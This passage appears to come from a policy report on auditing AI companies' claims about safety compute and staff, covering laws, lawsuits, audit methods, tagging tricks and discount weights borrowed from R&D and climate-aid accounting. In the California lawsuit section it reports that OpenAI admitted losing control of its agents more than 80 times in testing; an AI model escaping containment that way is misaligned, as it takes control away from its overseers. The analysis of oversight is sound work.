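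SB 53 also gives the state few ways to find out whether a statement is false. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, a date that a California Assembly committee chose to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments removed the audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

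### Two states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Older consumer laws cover more kinds of statements. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Florida must show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment.

The Florida complaint seems to be the closest an American government has come to challenging a safety resource figure in court. The state describes the 20% compute pledge and alleges that OpenAI gave the problem only 1% to 2% of its computing power. However, its list of deceptive statements omits the compute share. The list includes assurances that ChatGPT is safe and that OpenAI tests it adequately, as well as the claim that safety is a core part of the company's mission. If the state wins on that last claim, companies could face penalties even for general statements about their commitment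 to safety.

The state took its compute figures from the New Yorker, so the lawsuit isn't a second source for them. An analyst should give "1%-2%" the same weight in the court document as in the magazine. The lawsuit also dates the pledge to 2022, a year early, and leaves out that the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

California followed on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored and contained experimental models. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. But the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state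 can use it to enforce other laws.

The California case also suggests what legal compulsion can produce. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for evidence in late September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that outsiders could hardly have worked out. But the state also complains that OpenAI mostly sent public material and a few dozen redacted communications. A subpoena for chip records might meet the same resistance.

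### Europe's resource commitment

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of resources appropriate to the systemic risks of their models. These include "human resources", "financial resources" and "computational resources". The code sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts.

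A company could therefore break this commitment by giving its safety team too few chips, even if it had never published a figure, and it could publish a misleading figure while keeping the commitment. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A compute figure in such an answer would be better evidence than almost anything a company publishes, but outsiders might never see it. No fine over safety staff or compute appears to be public so far.

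### How to audit a compute share

Suppose a company announces that 5% of its compute goes to core safety work and lets an outside auditor check. She would need four things:

1. A list of every chip the company owns or rents, with its type and the hours it was available.
2. The job logs, which record who ran each job, on which chips and for how long.
3. A written rule for tagging jobs as safety work, which the company adopted before the period began.
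4. Access to the code, data and results of any job she picks.

She needs the chip types because chips differ so much in speed. If a safety team has 10% of the chips, all of them old, and the other chips are six times as fast, the team has less than 2% of the computing power.

The auditor doesn't have to read every job. Suppose the 50 largest jobs with a safety tag account for 80% of the tagged compute. She reads all 50 and finds that jobs worth 30% of the tagged compute were ordinary product training. She then draws a random sample of 200 smaller jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and finds that a fifth have the wrong tag. The genuine safety work is then 50% plus 16%, or 66%, of the tagged compute, which is 3.3% of the company's total.

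To check for safety work that nobody tagged, she also draws 500 untagged jobs in the same way and finds that ten are safety work.

| | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Jobs the company tagged as safety | 5.0% |
| Wrongly tagged jobs | −1.7% |
| Safety jobs without a tag | +1.9% |
| Auditor's estimate | 5.2% |

In this example the company's total is about right, although a third of its tagged compute isn't safety work. The estimate is rough because ten jobs out of 500 is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the untagged jobs is about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the total could be between 4.3% and 6.8%.

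To check OpenAI's pledge, the auditor would also need the purchase contracts, to establish how much compute OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023. The auditor could certify that alignment research had used a fifth of that compute without revealing the total, which OpenAI presumably regards as a trade secret.

### How tagging rules can be gamed

The easiest way to inflate the share is to tag a whole training run as safety because part of it served safety. If 2% of a run goes to teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, tagging the entire run multiplies its safety figure by fifty. A stricter rule would count only the extra compute the safety part required. That rule can undercount when safety affects the design of the whole run, so the auditor might report both figures.

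A company can also shrink the denominator, for example by leaving out the chips used to answer customers' questions. Or it can run pointless safety experiments on chips that would otherwise be idle at night. The logs would show that those chips were busy, and only someone who read the results would know that they had never been used. A team with a compute quota has some reason to run such experiments even if no manager asks.

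### How to audit a headcount

To check the staff figures, the auditor would start with payroll records, which show who worked at the company each month and which budget their pay came from. She would then need estimates of how people in mixed roles divided their time, preferably recorded each month, because few people can remember in December what they did in March. Interviews with a random sample of 30 or 40 people, without their managers present, would show whether the estimates were realistic.

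American companies that claim the federal research tax credit already have to show how much of their wage bill went to qualifying research, so asking for similar records of safety work isn't unreasonable. The credit also lets a company treat all of an employee's work as qualifying if at least 80% of it does. The same rule for safety would inflate the count, because 50 people who each spent 80% of their time on it would count as 50 FTE instead of 40. A company could also move people to the safety budget just before a year-end count and back in January, which is a good reason to use a monthly average.

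### What insiders can and can't reveal

Until such audits exist, current and former staff are often the only people who can contradict a company's figure. They may know that a team was renamed but kept doing the same work, that managers refused its requests for chips, or that the company defined "safety" more narrowly internally than in public. A good source can also explain how they know, which months they mean, and what total a percentage is based on.

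Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that he suspected other safety researchers who had left OpenAI shared his reasons, but that he couldn't speak for all of them. His count of the departures is stronger evidence than his account of other people's motives. Jan Leike's public statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", quoted by The Next Web, is good evidence of how he saw the company's priorities, but it doesn't include a number.

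Readers can't judge an anonymous source's access or motive, so they have to rely on the journalist. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But OpenAI also said that research leaders for different risks all reported to its head of safety, which is compatible with the reported arrangement. The dispute may have been mostly about the word "disbanded".

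Non-disparagement agreements bias the evidence in the company's favour. If six of twelve former employees think a safety figure is inflated and agreements silence five of them, a reporter will hear from one critic and six defenders. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents that departing staff would lose their vested shares if they refused to sign such an agreement. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but it doesn't protect people who talk to a reporter.

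*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that SB 53 protects some insiders who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A payroll clerk or a data-centre engineer, who might be best placed to know that a safety figure was false, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

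### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't give details.

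The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the testing nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

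Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and saw that Signal was automatically deleting their messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for the safety nonprofit Redwood Research at the time. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

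Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. The dispute depends on what the messages contained and what the rules allowed. If the messages have disappeared, the best evidence may be gone. Neither side has said that the firings were related to a staff or compute figure.

The dismissals still affect how to judge such figures. The three researchers said they feared that messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who don't know which conversation led to the dismissals have reason to be careful. Analysts should therefore give less weight than before to the fact that nobody inside OpenAI has disputed one of its safety figures. An auditor or evaluator also needs staff who will speak freely, so before an audit begins, the company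 should put in writing who may talk to her and what they may share.

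## Turn the checks into a discounted range

Few analysts will see a company's payroll or chip logs, but many still have to give a figure. It usually makes more sense to count part of a reported figure than to accept all of it or leave it out, and that requires discount weights. People who count research spending, climate aid and biodefense have dealt with the same problem for much longer than anyone has counted AI safety staff.

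### Relabeled research in Chinese tax returns

China's InnoCom programme cuts a company's profit tax if it spends enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, companies paid 15% instead of 25% if their R&D spending exceeded a set share of sales (6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones). A large company at 2.9% therefore had a strong reason to report slightly more R&D, and the cheapest way might have been to relabel some office costs as research.

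Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, separated real research from relabeled costs, using tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year:

1. They sorted companies by R&D as a share of sales and found clusters just above the thresholds. Small companies clustered only at 6%, medium-sized ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, so the tax cut was almost certainly the cause. But companies would cluster there whether or not the extra research was real.
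2. They looked for costs that would shrink if companies were relabeling. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as office salaries and business travel. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped sharply. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.
3. They checked whether companies were manipulating other figures, such as sales, and found no sign of it.
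4. They built a model in which each company chooses how much to invest in research and how much to relabel, and adjusted it until the simulated companies behaved like the real ones.

In the model, companies relabeled 24.2% of their reported R&D on average. The share ranged from 4.3% at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th, and companies with few good research opportunities relabeled the most. Overstating R&D a little cost companies little, but the cost rose quickly with the size of the overstatement.

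The drop in office costs might be partly real, since a company could cut its travel budget to pay for a laboratory. Chen and colleagues reran the model on the assumption that a quarter of the drop was real, and most of their estimates barely changed. Still, the 24.2% figure comes from a model rather than a review of invoices.

A discount also needs to be applied to the same quantity it was estimated from. In an earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) estimated that relabeling made up 30% of the *increase* in reported R&D. If a company's reported R&D rises from 100 to 150 and 15 of the extra 50 is relabeled, relabeling is 30% of the increase but only 10% of the total. Taking 30% off the total would remove 45, three times the relabeled amount.

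### Part-weights for climate aid

Donor governments have to work out how much of their foreign aid goes towards tackling climate change, although many projects have several purposes. Since 1998 they have scored each project by its stated purpose, using the Rio markers, a system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's current handbook, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), sets out the tests for scoring, and each has a rough counterpart in AI safety.

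| Score | Test for a climate project | AI safety counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (2) | Nobody would have funded it without the climate objective | A team that studies how to detect deceptive models |
| Significant (1) | It has another main purpose, but its designers adjusted it to serve the climate too | A product filter that engineers redesigned to block instructions for making pathogens |
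| Not targeted (0) | Officials assessed it and found no significant climate objective | A reliability team with a new name and the same work |
| Blank | Nobody has assessed it | A team that no outsider has looked into |

Under these rules, a health project that treats diseases spread by a warmer climate qualifies only if its designers were responding to climate change. A project will probably score 0 if it only avoids doing harm, obeys environmental law or uses ordinary efficient technology. Applied to AI, this second rule would exclude work that a company does only to comply with regulations, even if it prevents serious harm. The rule therefore suits a count of additional work better than a count of all safety work.

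The blank score is worth copying because it distinguishes cases nobody checked from cases where someone checked and found nothing. In most tables of AI safety staff, both count as zero.

The OECD's database lists a marked project at its full value, so the scores aren't amounts of money. The handbook calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. Carbon Brief's *COP29* points out that the markers were never meant to define how much climate finance a country provides, but governments use them that way because the UN offers no official guidance.

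Most donors turn scores into money by applying fixed weights. OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, 20 of which mainly use this method. Switzerland counts principal projects at 85%, and the other 19 count them at 100%. Most of the 20 count significant projects at between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count them at 100%. A $10 million road whose designers adjusted the plans for heavier floods would usually add $3 million to climate finance if Canada paid for it, $5 million if Japan did and $10 million if Poland did.

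Donors that assess projects one at a time tend to arrive at lower shares. For significant projects, the most common share at France's development agency was 22% or 23%, depending on the type of climate project. In Finland it was 10% or 20%. The comparison is rough because these countries fund different projects from the others, but it suggests that a flat 40% or 50% is somewhat high.

### What happened when outsiders recoded the projects

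In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2010, published in *World Development* in 2011), Michaelowa and Michaelowa checked donors' climate scores against the projects. They searched the descriptions of 636,962 aid activities from 1995 to 2008 for climate keywords, read the matches by hand and discarded most of them. They then reviewed 8,854 projects that donors had marked as climate-related but the keyword search had missed.

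Donors had marked 10,414 projects as climate-related. Of these, 4,321 (41%) were clearly relevant and 3,226 (31%) clearly were not. The descriptions of the other 2,867 had too little detail to judge. One clear error was a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The researchers also found 12,238 relevant projects that donors had not marked. Whether donors reported too many projects or too few depends on the definition. At the time, the marker officially covered only mitigation (reducing or capturing greenhouse gases) and excluded adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change).

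| What counts as climate-related | Projects that qualify | Projects donors marked | Donors' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation only | 6,052 | 10,414 | 72% too high |
| Mitigation, adaptation or other clear relevance | 16,559 | 10,414 | 37% too low |

On the broader definition, donors left out far more projects than they wrongly included, but someone who read only that 31% of the marks were wrong would assume that they had exaggerated. These are counts of projects, with a dam and a workshop each counted once, so the balance in dollars could be different.

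Donors marked irrelevant projects more often when green parties held more seats in parliament and less often under left-wing governments, so the errors weren't purely random. But these effects were small, and Michaelowa and Michaelowa also blamed confusion about the definition and careless coding, which is a reason not to infer deceit from a high error rate.

In *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) later recoded 63,195 marked projects from 2002 to 2018 and found that 48.6% were not climate-related. By then the OECD had introduced a separate marker for adaptation, so the earlier lack of one can't explain all of the errors.

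The European Union adapted the markers for its own budget, with weights of 0%, 40% and 100%. Using these weights, the European Commission reported spending €216 billion on climate action, or 20.1% of the 2014-2020 budget, just above its 20% target. The European Court of Auditors reapplied the same weights in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) and concluded that the total was at least €72 billion too high. That leaves about two-thirds of the reported amount, or 13% of the budget.

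Most of the difference came from farm spending, but some of the smaller problems are closer to those in AI safety figures:

- Rail projects got a weight of 100% under one fund and 40% under another.
- The Commission gave a programme for village services and renewal a weight of 40%. Of 17 projects the auditors had sampled, ten were local roads and only two had a link to climate action.
- Most of the €216 billion was planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent.
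- For one fund, the Commission counted national governments' contributions as EU spending.
- For another, it applied the next period's weights to earlier projects, which raised their climate total from €11 billion to €21 billion without any change in the projects.

The European Court of Auditors (2024) found similar problems in the EU's pandemic recovery fund, under which governments planned to spend about €275 billion on climate action. Euronews (2024) reported this planned spending as money the fund had already disbursed.

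A project can also deserve its label without being additional. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in "new and additional" climate finance. According to Carbon Brief's *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, much of the money came from existing aid budgets. A relevance weight doesn't account for this, so an analyst who cares about additional work has to estimate it separately.

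### Dedicated and multi-purpose biodefense money

American researchers who track spending on biodefense, the protection of people against biological attack, have put programmes with mixed purposes in a separate category instead of weighting their budgets. In a 2011 article in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, Crystal Franco and Tara Kirk Sell sorted federal civilian programmes into those devoted solely to biodefense and those that also had other goals, such as public health or basic science. They put the combined budget for fiscal 2012 at about $6.4 billion, of which only about 10% was for dedicated programmes.

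Readers can start from the $0.6 billion to estimate what the government would spend if it cared only about bioterrorism, or from the $6.4 billion to estimate what it could draw on in an attack. Someone who needs a single range could add a quarter to a half of the multi-purpose money to the $0.6 billion, which gives about $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion. Franco and Sell published the two parts separately, so readers can redo the sum with a different weight.

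### What carries over to AI safety

Analysts of AI safety can copy the scoring tests from climate aid and the separate totals from biodefense. They can also follow the Chinese study and look for whatever shrinks when the safety figure grows. If a company's safety staff rises by 150 and its reliability staff falls by 150 in the same quarter, analysts don't need a model to suspect relabeling.

The percentages themselves don't apply to AI companies. Chinese companies had to pass a known threshold to get a large tax cut, filled in a standard form and faced audits. An AI company gains something vaguer from a big safety team, such as goodwill or easier recruitment, and can define the team as it likes. It may relabel more than the Chinese companies did because nobody checks its figures, or less because it gains less.

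The main obstacle is missing data. The Michaelowas could recode aid projects because donors describe each one, however briefly, in a public database, but no such database exists for teams inside AI companies. An analyst would need each team's size before and after it got the safety label, a sentence or two on what it does, and the share of time its members spend on safety. Companies that publish a headcount rarely publish any of this.

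No AI safety analyst appears to have published a set of discount weights for company staff. The 2025 bottom-up count comes closest, since each entry is a judgement about how many people to count, but it doesn't compare those judgements with the companies' own claims. The guess that a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's listed staff time was relevant amounts to a weight of 0.25, but only for that organisation. Analysts who apply weights now should therefore say that they borrowed or invented them.

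### The method

The method has five steps, and the fourth will often send the analyst back to the first.

**1. Sorting the claim.** The first step is to convert headcount to full-time equivalents (FTE), then divide them into core safety work, dual-purpose work and renamed work. The OECD's test for a principal objective works well here. Under this test, a team isn't core if the company would have employed it even without any worry about serious harm. Teams that nobody could assess go in a separate group.

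**2. Each group gets a low and a high weight.** If group *i* has *nᵢ* FTE and its weight lies between *lᵢ* and *hᵢ*, the accepted total lies between Σ*nᵢlᵢ* and Σ*nᵢhᵢ*. The weight should reflect only the nature of the work. If a team of 20 is already counted as 10 FTE because its members spend half their time on safety, a weight of 0.5 for the same reason would discount the team twice.

**3. Remove double counts.** Some people may be on two teams' lists, and some organisations may already be in the total that the claim will be added to. For climate projects that serve both mitigation and adaptation, the OECD adds the two amounts and subtracts the overlap.

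**4. Compare with the period before the label.** The analyst should check what the same people did a year earlier and whether another department shrank as the safety team grew. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* treats a large jump in the climate-marked share of aid within a narrow sector as a hint that reporting has changed, but notes that donors' priorities may really have changed. Similarly, some staff may really have moved to new safety work, and the analyst should re-sort those who have.

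**5. Report the range with its reasons.** Give the original claim, the size of each group, both weights and the evidence for them. A reader who disagrees with one weight can then change it and recalculate the range.

### A claim of 300 safety staff

Suppose a company says it employs 300 safety staff, all full-time. A year ago it reported 120, and its product reliability department had 350 people. The department now has 200. The company seems to have hired 30 safety staff and moved 150 people from reliability. The recent work and job descriptions of those 150 look the same as before, so the analyst puts them in the renamed group.

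| Group | Claimed FTE | Low weight | High weight | Accepted FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety work | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Dual-purpose work | 90 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.5 to 45 |
| Renamed product staff | 150 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 15 |
| Total | 300 | | | 82.5 to 120 |

The weights for dual-purpose work are close to those that climate donors use for significant projects, but the range starts lower because donors that assess projects individually often arrive at less than 30%. The upper weight for renamed staff is 0.1 because some of them may already have been doing a little safety work in the reliability department.

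The analyst now adds the company to the technical part of the 2025 bottom-up count, which totals 604 FTE without it. Taking the claim at face value gives a total of 904, while using the range gives about 687 to 724. The claim therefore overstates the total by 25% to 32%, but it overstates the company's own figure by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6.

If the count already listed the company with 40 FTE, the analyst would have to remove those 40 first. The total would then be 864 at face value and about 647 to 684 after discounting, so the face-value total would be 26% to 34% too high. If the true figure elsewhere were 1,000 instead of 604, the same claim would inflate the total by only 16% to 20%.

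Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | Accepted FTE | Overstatement of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 to 120 | 25% to 32% |
| Core weight of 0.8 to 1 | 70.5 to 120 | 25% to 34% |
| Dual-purpose weight of 0.1 to 0.5 | 69 to 120 | 25% to 34% |
| Renamed weight of 0 to 0.3 | 82.5 to 150 | 20% to 32% |
| 50 of the renamed staff are doing core work | 132.5 to 165 | 18% to 23% |

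With the original weights, the dual-purpose group accounts for most of the uncertainty, 22.5 of the 37.5 FTE between the low and high totals. But the renamed group is the largest, so the same error in its weight changes the total more. Raising its weight by 0.1 adds 15 FTE, compared with 9 for the dual-purpose group and 6 for the core group.

The sorting affects the range most. If 50 of the 150 relabeled staff had moved to core safety work, the new range would lie entirely above the old one. Finding out what the former reliability staff do now is therefore a better use of an analyst's time than choosing between 0.25 and 0.3.

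The analyst should also recheck the accepted share, because 28% to 40% of the claim is low compared with other cases. The EU's auditors accepted about two-thirds of reported climate spending, and the Chinese study implies that about three-quarters of reported R&D was real. A company can be much worse than those averages, but the analyst should have specific evidence that it is. In this case, 150 people moved out of the reliability department and their work seems not to have changed.

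In a report, the entry might read: "The company claims 300 safety staff. We accept 83 to 120 FTE. We count all 60 people in core research, a quarter to a half of the 90 in dual-purpose work, and at most a tenth of the 150 who came from product reliability, because we found no change in what they do. The weights are our judgement."

### Objections to discounting

The weights are judgements, so an analyst who dislikes a company can choose low ones. Reasonable people can also differ widely, as the climate donors do when some count a significant project at 30% and others at 100%. More data doesn't correct a weight for dual-purpose work that is too low, because the same weight applies to every company in the table and the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

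The analyst can at least make the judgement harder to bias. She should publish the weights before looking at any company's figures, and have a second person sort a sample of teams without seeing her answers. If the two disagree about 20 of the 90 dual-purpose staff, the range should include both answers. If she later changes a weight, she should recalculate the earlier years too, so that the revision doesn't look like growth or decline in the field.

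Another objection is that a single discount for all companies punishes those that report accurately. If two companies each report 100 safety staff and resemble the Chinese companies at the 10th and 90th percentiles, one really has about 96 and the other 58. A flat discount of 24% gives both 76. The total of 152 is close to the true 154, but the discount undercounts the more accurate company by 20 and overcounts the other by 18. Once companies learn about the discount, they also have a reason to inflate their figures to offset it. A company with 100 real safety staff can report 132 and still be counted as having about 100.

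An analyst can fix this by setting separate weights for each group within each company and basing the width of the range on the quality of the evidence. If a company lists its teams, tasks and time shares, and former staff or published work support a sample of them, the analyst can use its figures with a narrow range. If it gives only a total that nobody could disprove, the range should be wide but not automatically low, because a vague company may still be doing safety work. A company that wants a better entry then has to publish more detail rather than a larger total.

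Analysts most often overlook the objection that discounting can only lower a figure. If they check everyone a company counts as safety staff but never look for people it left out, their total will be biased downward even if every weight is right. This bias can be large. In climate aid, removing the 3,226 wrongly marked projects from the donors' list would have cut the total from 10,414 to 7,188, moving it further from the true number of relevant projects, which was at least 16,559 on the broader definition.

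So the table needs a row for uncounted work, and the analyst should search for that work about as thoroughly as she checks the claim. Suppose the company with 300 claimed safety staff has 1,700 other employees and lets her interview a random 100 of them. Four spend half their time on core safety work, for example by building systems that monitor AI agents. Scaled up to all 1,700, that is 34 FTE. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such employees is wide, from about 1% to 10%, so the range for uncounted work is 9 to 84 FTE.

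Adding this row changes the company's range from 82.5–120 to about 92–204 FTE. The claim of 300 is still too high, but it now overstates the field's total by 12% to 30%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about people the company never claimed, and interviewing 400 of them instead of 100 would roughly halve that uncertainty. An outsider who can't interview anyone should still put a range in that row and mark it as a guess.
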